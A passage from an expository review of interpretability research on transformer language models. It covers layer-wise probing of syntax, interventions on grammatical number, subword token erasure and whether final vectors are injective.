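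An average over short and long examples can then put two tasks in the wrong order. In an invented example, dependencies have an expected layer of 3 for short contexts and 6 for long ones, while named entities have 4 and 7. Dependencies come earlier at both lengths. But if 80% of the dependencies in the test set are long and 90% of the entities are short, the averages are 5.4 for dependencies and 4.3 for entities, so dependencies seem to come later. Slobodkin and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of lengths, but a higher one when they compared dependencies spanning at least nine tokens with entities spanning three to five.

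A fairer comparison gives both tasks the same mixture of lengths. For tasks 1 and 2, Slobodkin and colleagues calculate

Σ_c [E(layer | length c, task 2) − E(layer | length c, task 1)] · P(c | task 1)

where E is the expected layer and P(c | task 1) is the share of task 1's examples that have length c. In one pair of tasks, this correction changed the gap by 1.24 layers and made it more than 50 times as large. In another it removed 86% of the gap. Some pairs changed places.

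By freely choosing the lengths of the examples for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. Some of these rankings rely on unnatural test sets in which one task has only long examples and another only short ones. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so about 96% of the possible orders never occur, and the kind of task evidently matters too. The result undermines the inference from average layers that the model parses a sentence before it identifies names. They reproduced the 2019 measurements and dispute only that interpretation.

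### Does the order survive in GPT-style models?

*Derivational Probing* (2025) looks for an order within a single task. It uses Hewitt and Manning's tree probe to compute an expected layer for parts of a sentence's grammatical tree. In "The concert caused a major stir", one link joins "major" to "stir" inside a phrase, while others join "caused" to its subject and object. In tests on 50,000 single-clause sentences, the links inside phrases had lower expected layers than the links to the main verb in both sizes of BERT, so BERT seems to build small phrases before it assembles the clause.

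However, links inside a phrase tend to be shorter than links to the verb, so the length effect that Slobodkin and colleagues describe could explain some of this. The study also reports that agreement errors are associated with badly timed assembly of the clause, as in "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", where the verb has to agree with "consultants". But when the models failed, BERT-base tended to assemble the clause too early and BERT-large too late. With only 16 and 17 failures out of 1,000 sentence pairs, this is weak evidence for a theory of timing.

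GPT-2 doesn't show the order found in BERT. In both sizes tested, the expected layers for phrases and for the whole clause are close together, which suggests that GPT-2 builds them in parallel. The method can't measure how structure develops from word to word as GPT-2 processes a sentence from left to right. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that BERT's order holds in the kind of model most people use today.

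Studies of newer models find grammatical information at almost every depth. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained probes on every layer of 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in six languages. The probes had to identify a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. For English, a linear probe's accuracy was about 90% to 100% throughout the network. Accuracy was a little lower in Turkish, where words have many more forms. Selectivity for inflection, measured with control tasks, stayed at roughly 40 to 60 points. Most errors came from rare categories, such as comparatives and superlatives.

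Inflection is hard to place in a pipeline if it is readable at every layer. But it is an easy case, because it often shows in a word's spelling. The "-ed" in "walked" marks the past tense, so no layer needs to compute it. A flat curve for inflection therefore doesn't rule out an order among labels that depend on context.

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tests for clause structure, which can't be read from a single word's spelling. It uses a distinction from minimalist syntax, a theory in the tradition of Noam Chomsky that divides the building of a sentence into units called phases. Finite clauses, such as "that she left", have more of these units than infinitival ones, which have more than bare ones, such as "her leave" in "I saw her leave". In all 13 models tested, among them Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models, finite clauses produced the largest separation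 in the vectors. This effect was statistically significant in 94% of the layers in the median model and 63% in the lowest-scoring one. The effect of infinitival clauses was weaker and limited to fewer layers. These results are better evidence against a single "syntax layer" than against a peak somewhere in the network, because an effect that is significant in most layers can still be much stronger in some of them.

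*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles that appeared up to July 2025. In the 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to read, the most common answer is the middle layers, though the studies usually describe the information as stronger there, not exclusive to those layers. Graichen and colleagues see a gradual, overlapping change with depth instead of a strict pipeline, and cite a 2022 re-examination by Jingcheng Niu and colleagues in support. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in their database, so the evidence for any order comes largely from the models in which the pipeline was first found.

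A label's score can peak in the middle layers even when its expected layer is early. If the score rises steeply in the first few layers and then slowly to a maximum halfway through the network, most of the gain comes early although the best layer is in the middle. The safest conclusion is that context-dependent grammar becomes easier to read from the vectors over the first half of the network, with local relations tending to come first in BERT. The evidence for separate stages of tagging, parsing and meaning is much weaker.

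### Are these the linguist's categories?

All of these probes learn from labels that linguists chose, so they can't discover that a model divides language up in some other way. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, avoid trained probes altogether. They hide a word x_i from BERT with the mask symbol and record the vector that BERT produces at its position. Then they hide another word x_j as well and record the vector again. The impact of x_j on x_i is the distance between the two vectors:

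f(x_i, x_j) = distance(H(x without x_i)_i, H(x without x_i and x_j)_i)

Here H(…)_i is BERT's vector at position i. Repeating this for all pairs of words gives a table of impacts, and a standard algorithm finds the tree that best fits the table. The method doesn't learn from grammatical labels, although Wu, Chen and colleagues gave it the root word of each tree.

On 1,000 English sentences, the method attached 41.7% of the words to the same word as in the linguists' trees, compared with 10.2% when BERT had random weights. But attaching every word to the next one gives 35.0%, so most of the links the method recovers seem to be short and simple. Impact also depends on more than grammar. The words in "Capitol Hill", for example, help predict each other because they so often occur together.

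The results improve if the direction of a link is ignored, with BERT getting 52.1% of the links right, against 39.9% for attaching each word to the next. In "It closed on Sunday", for example, the tree from BERT makes "on" the head of "on Sunday", while the annotators chose "Sunday". Linguists disagree about this, and another established annotation scheme makes "on" the head. When Wu, Chen and colleagues gave the trees from BERT to a sentiment classifier, it did at least as well as with trees from a parser built on a human-designed scheme. Perturbed masking gives one set of trees for the whole model, so it can't show in what order the layers build them. It does suggest that BERT learned something about which words belong together, without learning one particular school's way of drawing the tree.

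Parts of speech offer a simpler test, because there are few of them. If a model kept a "noun" label and a "verb" label, we might find a single feature for each. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. They took about 250,000 English words that linguists had tagged with 17 parts of speech, and trained a classifier for each tag on the features active at each word. The classifiers worked well for most tags, but none of the tags had a feature to itself.

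To see how many features a tag needs, the researchers ranked the features by their weight in that tag's classifier, then took features from the top of the list until 95% of the words with that tag activated at least one of them. The groups for all 17 tags contained 498 features in total, 12% of which belonged to more than one group. A classifier that used only these 498 was about 89% accurate on new text, roughly the same as one that used all the features. Replacing half of them with randomly chosen features reduced accuracy to 69%. The information about parts of speech is therefore concentrated in a small fraction of the features, though far more than one per tag.

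The groups also activate on words with other tags. In simple sentences such as "I see the dog", the group for a word's own tag was active about 94% of the time, but only about a fifth of all group activations matched the word's tag. Some of the mismatches came from features that respond to the first word of any text. Others reflect real ambiguities in English. The noun and verb groups overlap on words that can be either, such as "drink", and the groups for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions overlap on words such as "after" and "since". Adjective features also tend to be active on nouns, perhaps because adjectives and nouns often occur side by side.

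Bondielli and colleagues applied the autoencoder to only one layer, the 30th of 32, so they can't say when these groups form. Their probes on the ordinary vectors got 88% of the tags right at the token embeddings and 92% at layer 30. The tag sets differ from those in the BERT study, but in both studies nearly nine tags in ten are readable before the first layer runs. A control probe with random tags scored 54%, so memorizing words explains some, but not all, of the later accuracy.

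The size of a group may also reflect the words in a category more than any abstract idea of the category. Small closed classes such as determiners need fewer features than nouns or verbs. Bondielli and colleagues favour the explanation that each of these few features responds to a particular word, such as "the" or "a", though a general "determiner" label would fit the small number equally well. In their test sentences, the response is constant when the determiner is always "the", and varies only when the sentences alternate between "a", "an" and no determiner. A single grammatical category may therefore correspond to several features in the model that respond to particular words and contexts.

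## Does the model use the grammatical labels that can be read from it?

In Lee and Trott's example, "cash" carries the note "verb" so that later layers can use it. A probe can't show that later layers use such labels, so researchers test this with interventions.

### Why a readable property may do nothing

Suppose the stream has a direction f, of length one, for "plural". A later block takes its input by multiplying the stream by a matrix W. If W sends f to zero, deleting the plural component makes no difference to that block:

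W(h − (f · h)f) = Wh − (f · h)Wf = Wh

(This ignores the normalization before each block.) A probe has its own weights, so it can detect f even if every later matrix in the model cancels it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) calls an encoding "functional" if the model uses it and "spurious" if only the probe does.

A probe can also succeed by reading something that only correlates with the property, a problem that *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises for probes of grammatical categories. English determiners, for example, are very common, so a vector that held only a word's frequency would help a probe identify them.

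*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to compare the features that a probe weights most heavily with those that affect the output of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The two rankings overlap by only about 12%. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equally large set of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

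Deletion can also mislead, because if a model keeps two copies of a property, deleting one may have no effect even though the model normally uses that copy. A large effect is therefore better evidence that the model uses a property than a small effect is that it doesn't.

### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted grammatical properties from BERT-base's vectors and measured how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from the vectors, then deleted the directions it used. Other directions could still carry the property, so they repeated both steps until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with many labels, this can delete hundreds of directions. Deleting that many could harm the model whatever they contain, so for comparison they also deleted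 the same number of random directions.

The table gives their results for BERT's last layer. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
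| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that can be read from BERT's last layer but isn't used there. A probe identifies the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the more common answer, yet deleting this information slightly improves word prediction. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target words and deleted phrase boundaries from earlier layers, the effect was largest in layers 5 to 7, though still small. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and no longer use them by the last.

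Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict the damage (rank correlation 0.085). But six is a small sample, and the method deleted very different numbers of directions for different properties. In the table, the model's accuracy falls further the more directions are deleted, so the damage partly reflects how much the method removed. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for this reason.

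Some of the damage also comes from deleting so much of the vector. BERT-base has only 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 leaves almost nothing, whatever they contain. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, random deletion this time lowered accuracy more than targeted deletion for two of the three. The paper also tested a more precise method, which deletes one direction per label: the direction from the average vector of the words with that label to the average of all the others. This lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% for grammatical relations, 65.4% for the 45 tags and 86.9% for the 12 tags, while deleting as many random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT does seem to use this information, but its accuracy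 depends on it much less than the original experiment suggested. How well probes can read a label is still a poor guide to how much BERT uses it, since they read the two sets of tags about equally well but deleting the finer set lowered accuracy four times as much.

The damage also varies by type of word. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, deleting the 12 tags reduced its accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a". Knowing that a hidden word is a determiner leaves only a few likely words, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. It is therefore hard to tell whether the deletion removed a general "determiner" label or the information that the word was "the". The same doubt applies to the features that Bondielli and colleagues found for determiners in Llama 3 8B.

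### Turning a singular into a plural

Reversing a property is a stricter test than deleting it. If a direction encodes grammatical number, reversing it should make the model choose the wrong verb form and change nothing else. Subject-verb agreement suits this test because English number has only two values and the verb shows which one the model used.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, gave BERT sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with the main verb hidden, and checked whether it preferred "is" or "are". They used a series of probes to find k perpendicular directions b_j that separate singular from plural subjects, then changed the vector to

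h − α Σ_j (b_j · h) b_j

Setting α = 1 deletes the grammatical number component, and setting α = 2 reverses it. The effect was strongest with α = 5 and eight directions. BERT originally chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time, but changing every position at layer 8 made it choose the wrong one 84.6% of the time.

An α of 5 reverses the number component and makes it four times as large, so the resulting vectors may be unlike any that BERT normally produces. But the change left BERT's predictions for words other than nouns and verbs intact, while the same change along eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, 53 times as high.

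Changing only the vector at the subject's position at layer 8 had much less effect, and BERT still chose the correct verb 57.5% of the time. This seems to be because some sentences mark the subject's number twice. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", both "author" and "admires" are singular. In such sentences, changing the subject's vector had no effect, even when the vector for "admires" was changed too, so the information must have spread to other words. When the subject was the only clue to its number, changing its vector alone at any layer up to the sixth reversed nearly every answer.

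Lasri and colleagues traced how grammatical number (singular or plural) passes from noun to verb in BERT by deleting it from one or the other. Deleting it from the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8, and deleting it from the masked verb hurt only after layer 9, so most of the transfer is over by about layer 8. Blocking attention from the verb's position to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Blocking attention to the noun from every position lowered it by up to 40 points, which means that much of the information travels through other words. They also found that BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Deleting the verb directions from a noun, or the noun directions from a verb, did little harm.

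Larger GPT-style models respond to a similar intervention. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports a single direction for subject-verb agreement in the late layers of six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 32B. After "The key next to the cabinets", one model gave "is" a probability of 0.51 and "are" 0.06. Reversing the direction changed these to 0.01 and 0.75. When Schiffman reversed it throughout a longer text, GPT-2 Medium wrote that "all men is created equal, that they is endowed by their Creator". The model also made errors with verbs such as "has" and "have", although Schiffman had found the direction using only forms of "to be".

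### The route from "keys" to "are"

After "The keys to the cabinet", a GPT-style model predicts the verb from the vector at "cabinet". Because "cabinet" is singular, information that "keys" is plural has to reach that position before the model can correctly predict a plural verb.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, worked out much of this route in a Pythia model with one billion parameters and 16 layers. They measure agreement by the gap

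G = log(probability of the correct verb / probability of the wrong one)

which averages 3.48 in the intact model, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. They then isolated 18 neurons and one attention head. Fixing these at their average values reduced the gap to 0.76, a loss of 78%. Giving them the values they have in the matching sentence with "key" instead of "keys" moved the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to a complete reversal.

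The number feature probably comes from the token embedding and the first layer's MLP block. Ten of the neurons, in layers 2 to 13, act at "keys" and respond strongly to plural nouns. The head, in layer 14, copies the number information to "cabinet". Eight more neurons in the last two layers then adjust the verbs' scores, some towards the correct form and some against it. The head's output has 256 dimensions, but one accounts for nearly all of its effect on agreement.

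Yao and colleagues built this circuit partly by hand and say it is not the complete mechanism. A second head and some neurons at "to" also carry grammatical number. But the same components work on Wikipedia sentences, with losses of 73% and reversals of 82%, so they are not specific to one sentence pattern.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had earlier built agreement circuits out of SAE features in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. For sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", they found two routes from the subject to the verb. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly make matching verbs more likely. In the other, features that detect the end of the relative clause help move this information to that position.

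Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's agreement behaviour, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The gap between this and Yao and colleagues' 18 neurons may be due to differences in the tests as well as the models. Marks and colleagues fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value, while Yao and colleagues changed the circuit and left the rest of the model running. The error terms contain whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The one circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand, with 86 nodes, explained only 21% of the behaviour.

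### One plural label or several?

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied the same small Pythia model in more detail and repeated part of the work on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs on what each block adds to the stream, and on the token embeddings. They looked for features whose strengths differ between sentences such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees", then gave each feature the strength it has in the other sentence. To avoid results that depend on one verb, they measured the preference for singular verbs, B, over 367 pairs such as "is/are" and "goes/go". The effect of making a plural feature singular is

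(B after the change − B for the plural sentence) / (B for the singular sentence − B for the plural sentence)

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that changing the feature did as much as changing the noun.

Nearly all the features they found in the embeddings mark plurals, so singular seems to be the default. In sentences like the one about the dogs, changing the strongest of these features from plural to singular had an effect of 0.64 in Pythia and 0.56 in Gemma, while the reverse change had effects of only 0.21 and 0.26. In Llama, however, the reverse change had the larger effect (0.69 against 0.46). The neurons that Yao and colleagues found at the subject also fit a singular default, because they respond to singular nouns about as weakly as to words that aren't nouns. The features that select verbs in Pythia are more balanced, with one for singular verbs and another for plural ones.

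Pythia also has several plural features for nouns. One is strongest on people and occupations, such as "children" and "farmers", another on objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets", and a third on words about art, religion and communication. Some may be artefacts, since an SAE can split one feature into several. The larger models each had one dominant plural feature and a few weaker ones.

Some of Pythia's agreement mistakes come from where it copies number information. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister". But Pythia copies a plural feature from "lawyers" to every later position in the clause, including "minister", where the feature makes a plural verb more likely. Removing the feature there made singular verbs more likely.

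Solinsky and Pakhomov also found features that would have misled a simpler study. Only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia affect its choice of verb. Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers added it at the end of sentences like the one about the dogs, but it normally follows the number of the nearer noun, "woman", and plays no part in agreement with "dogs". An intervention can therefore show that a model would respond to a feature without showing that the model normally uses it in that way.

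### How far agreement supports the label picture

Of the grammatical properties researchers have tested, number (singular or plural) comes closest to a label. The model's signal for number varies in strength with the property, later components depend on that signal, and reversing it changes verbs predictably with few side effects.

Even so, it is not the same vector for every word it applies to, as a label would have to be. BERT uses different directions for number in nouns and verbs, and small Pythia models seem to use different ones for people and things. In the larger Pythia model, Yao and colleagues found one direction for number at each layer, but the direction changed with depth as MLP blocks added more information about number.

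The token embedding of "keys" already encodes that the word is plural, so the layers don't have to add that label. They mostly strengthen this information and move it to other positions, where it no longer describes the word at that position. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, the plural feature at "cabinet" describes "keys" or the coming verb.

The harder part of agreement is identifying "keys" as the subject rather than "cabinet". Solinsky and Pakhomov found no "subject" feature in the query and key vectors that direct attention to the right noun, though they had expected one. When they deleted the SAE's features one at a time from an important query vector, 11.0% of the deletions at least halved the transfer of grammatical number, compared with 11.6% when they deleted random directions. The model clearly finds the subject, but nobody has shown that it uses a label to do so.

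Most meaning also differs from grammatical number, which has two values, comes with the noun and shows up in a single word of output. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to notice which name occurs twice and choose the other. Schiffman could not reduce this ability to one direction in any of his six models. Disabling it took between 16 and 143 dimensions, spread over the repeated name and the last word.

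It is even less certain that models use relations between concepts, such as that between "robin" and "bird". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that these relations are linearly readable in all four models it tests. But in Qwen3 14B, changing the directions that carry them often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

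## Does a vector go on standing for its own token?

In the label picture, the token embedding e stays in the sum at every depth, so the vector at "keys" should remain recognizable as a vector for "keys". But the layers could instead cancel e, or add so much to it that e makes up little of the sum.

### What training does to the current token

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained transformers of the same design on the same text for three different tasks: predicting the next word, filling in blanks as BERT does, and translating. They then estimated the mutual information between each vector and the token at its position, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the token. To make this feasible, they took five million vectors for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters,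 and used each vector's cluster in place of the vector.

In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next one rose. The translation model lost less information about the current token, presumably because translation depends on the exact words. In the blank-filling model, this information fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the token at that position. Voita and colleagues infer that this model recovers some of the token's identity from the surrounding words. But the clusters reflect only what most affects the distances between vectors, so the token's identity could also seem to vanish and return because its share of the vector shrinks and then grows.

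Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, asked how well a single fixed vector could replace all the vectors that a model gives a word in different sentences. If those vectors form the rows of a matrix with singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, the share of their variance that the best single direction explains is

σ_1² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

Ethayarajh measured how much of the variation among a word's vectors in different sentences could be explained by a single direction. Vectors in the same layer tend to point in similar directions whatever the word, so Ethayarajh subtracted the share that one direction explains for a random mixture of words. The remainder averaged less than 5% in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. A word's vectors in different sentences also became less alike in deeper layers. The vectors for "the", "of" and "to" varied more than most,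 although these words have few distinct senses, so the models are not just choosing from a short list of senses for each word.

A share of 5% can still be enough to identify a word. Suppose the token contributes a fixed vector of length 1, and context adds a perpendicular vector of length 5, spread over many directions. The token then accounts for 1/(1 + 25), or about 4%, of the squared length, yet a probe along the token's direction would recover it perfectly. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that most of BERT's vectors can still be matched to their tokens. Picking the most similar token embedding worked well up to layer 4 and less well after that, but another test identified 94% of tokens at layer 12. The paper adds that identifying a token doesn't show how much of the vector still represents it.

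The steady decline that Voita and colleagues saw in their next-word model doesn't appear in newer models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify each token from its vector in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several models built for text search. The probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. They partly recovered, then got worse again near the end, where the vector has to predict the next token.

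Rizwan and colleagues compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a near-copy that shared most of its words but meant something else. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the near-copy. Failures were most common at about the same depth where the probes had most trouble identifying individual tokens. Shared words evidently still made whole sentences look alike there, so a token becoming harder to identify is not, by itself, evidence that its vector has moved into an abstract space of meaning.

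### Words in pieces

The idea that layers add labels to a token's vector has a more basic problem with words that span several tokens. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Attaching a label such as "compass direction" to "astern" is of little use if the vector still stands for "astern".

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict the token at a position and each of the three before it. On ordinary text, accuracy fell gradually with depth. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, it fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the earlier tokens in the name or word. Feucht and colleagues call this sharp drop erasure. Accuracy dropped much less at the first and middle tokens of names, which counts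 against the explanation that the probes were trained on too few names.

They also tried to use erasure to list the strings a model treats as words, by searching 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences whose tokens become hard to read from their vectors between layers 1 and 9. About 45% of the roughly 1,800 sequences found for Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, but only 5% of the 900 or so found for Llama 3 were. The search missed the great majority of such words in both models. Erasure shows up clearly on average, but it is a poor way to tell whether a model treats a particular string as a word.

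In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector at a word's last token comes to represent the whole word as the pieces fade. They split words that normally have their own token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked which token embedding was closest to the vector at the last piece. By layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, it was the embedding of the whole word in more than 80% of cases. Words that always span several tokens have no such embedding, so for these the researchers inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word up to 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the full word.

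Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether later layers use the fused word. They split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital, which it got right 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 41% when they deleted the few MLP outputs that resembled the country's name, and to 74% when they deleted the same number of MLP outputs at random. The word-level content therefore matters to the answer, though some of the drop comes from deleting any MLP outputs.

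Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the roles of attention and MLP blocks in combining the pieces of a split word. They ran Llama 2 7B on split words and compared the vector at the last piece, near the end of the network, with the one the model computes for the unsplit word. By this measure, "po" + "or" gives a good match for "poor", but "err" + "or" gives a bad match for "error". They then copied the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (counting from 0) from the "poor" run into the "error" run. In pairs like this one, which share their last piece, this moved the result 53% of the way to the other word. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the result only 1%, while copying the MLP output moved it 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier piece, and the MLP block combines it with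 the current piece. The two blocks had the same roles in twelve models from eight families, though the process took more layers in some models than in others.

The two papers disagree about what the MLP blocks do. Kaplan and colleagues think the blocks retrieve a stored word. Busigin and Pinter reject this because the result improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP output from zero to its normal size. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because scaling up a retrieved word vector would also improve the result smoothly.

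### "Calgary", layer by layer

All three studies used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, so we can combine their results into a rough timetable for one name. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "Calgary", which the model splits into the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary". The timings below are averages for other words, and those from Busigin and Pinter come only from words they split artificially.

| Layer | The vector at "ary" |
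|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | It is the embedding of "ary", the same as in any other word with that token. |
| 0 to 2 | Attention brings in information about "g" and "Cal". Some of the information about "Cal" arrives through the vector at "g", which has already taken it in. |
| 3 to 5 | MLP blocks combine the pieces. By layer 5, the vector holds most of what the model needs to represent the whole word. |
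| 5 to 7 | If we insert the vector into a prompt that asks for a repetition, the model has its best chance of writing "Calgary". Linear probes have growing trouble finding "Cal", "g" or "ary". |
| 8 onwards | Attention from "ary" to the earlier pieces is low. Later layers can add facts about the city and, eventually, a prediction of the next token. |

The vector at "g" passes on only some of the information about the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted the middle position of three-token words, the match with the whole word fell by at most 9%, so most of that information must reach the last piece directly.

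*Patchscopes* (2024) takes the vector at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from Llama, and has the model describe each one. For layers 1 to 3, the model describes Wales, the country. For layers 4 and 5, it describes a royal title without identifying who holds it, and for layer 6, it describes Diana herself. The model draws on its own knowledge to write these descriptions and may add details that the vector lacks. Still, the subject changes from a place to a title to a person, which is hard to describe as a set of labels added to the token "Wales".

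One could keep the label picture by letting the base of the sum change. The vector would stand for a token in the first few layers and then for a word or name, and the labels would describe that word or name. This drops the condition that e stays in the sum, but keeps the idea that the vector describes something in the text at or just before its position.

### Recoverable is not the same as readable

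A mathematical result from 2025 seems to contradict all this talk of loss. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that GPT-style models almost never give two different texts the same final vector. If r(s) is the vector at the last position of text s, then with probability one

s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

A function with this property is called injective. Since each vector depends only on the text up to its own position, the result applies to every position. The final vector at "ary" therefore determines the token "ary" and every token before it.

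Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the vectors for two texts as a function of the model's weights. If the model's activation functions are smooth, this function is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. This one isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two texts, for example by making a head attend to the first token where they differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the vectors equal. The paper also shows that a step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't make the vectors equal either.

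In each of several models, they also compared the vectors for 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They then built an algorithm that recovers a text from its vectors. It starts at the first position and tries tokens until the model produces exactly the observed vector, then does the same at the second position with the first token in place, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's vectors, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

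This algorithm requires the vectors at all 20 positions and, with GPT-2's vocabulary, tries at most about a million candidates. In principle, the last vector alone also determines the prompt, but a blind search would have to cover around 10⁹⁴ possibilities. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

In this respect, the vector is like a file's checksum, a short code that in practice differs for every file. You can identify the file by computing the checksums of candidate files and looking for a match, but you can't read its contents from the checksum itself. A transformer's layers can't run such a search because they read the vector only through fixed matrices.

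Suppose that the choice between two tokens changes one entry of the vector by 0.001, while context changes the same entry by up to 10. The vectors can still differ for every text, but no fixed weight on that entry will tell the two tokens apart. The recovery algorithm succeeds because it has all the earlier tokens and can rerun the model on them to account exactly for the effect of context. A linear probe and the matrices in later layers must use the same weights in every context. The injectivity proof and the finding of erasure are therefore compatible, because when a probe fails, the information is still in the vector, but not in a form that the probe can use.

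An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from vectors to the model's output. Two different texts almost surely give different probabilities for the next token, so those probabilities also determine the entire text in principle. Few people would say that they represent the text's first sentence, so injectivity alone doesn't establish what a vector stands for.

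The proof also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. In a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, such as Llama 3.1 8B, each token in a text takes about 17 bits to specify. There are therefore more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, so some texts must share a vector. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, which may be why tests on real text find no two that share a vector. But Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) that certain different inputs give final vectors that are arbitrarily close together. With ordinary rounding, the model can't respond differently to these inputs, which leads to mistakes in counting and copying.

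A model can recover more from its own vectors than a linear probe can, but less than an exhaustive search can. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took the vector at the last token of a name and had the model generate the full name from that vector alone. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only one extra vector for each layer to serve as the instruction. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, but the best result for arbitrary three-token sequences was only 9%.

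Common names were easier to recover than rare ones, and frequency mattered more than the number of tokens. This suggests that the vector mostly identifies a familiar name, which the model can then spell out, rather than storing each of the name's tokens. When Morand and colleagues also gave the model the original sentence, the success rate rose to 93%. The vector at a name's last token therefore doesn't have to preserve the name's other tokens, because attention can usually retrieve them from the earlier positions.

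### Do deep layers need context in what they copy?

Value vectors supply the information an attention head copies from other positions. They are normally computed from the residual stream, so the value vector for "bank" can depend on all the text before it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, trained models in which some layers computed value vectors directly from the token embedding. In those layers, "bank" has the same value vector in every sentence, although the queries and keys still depend on context.

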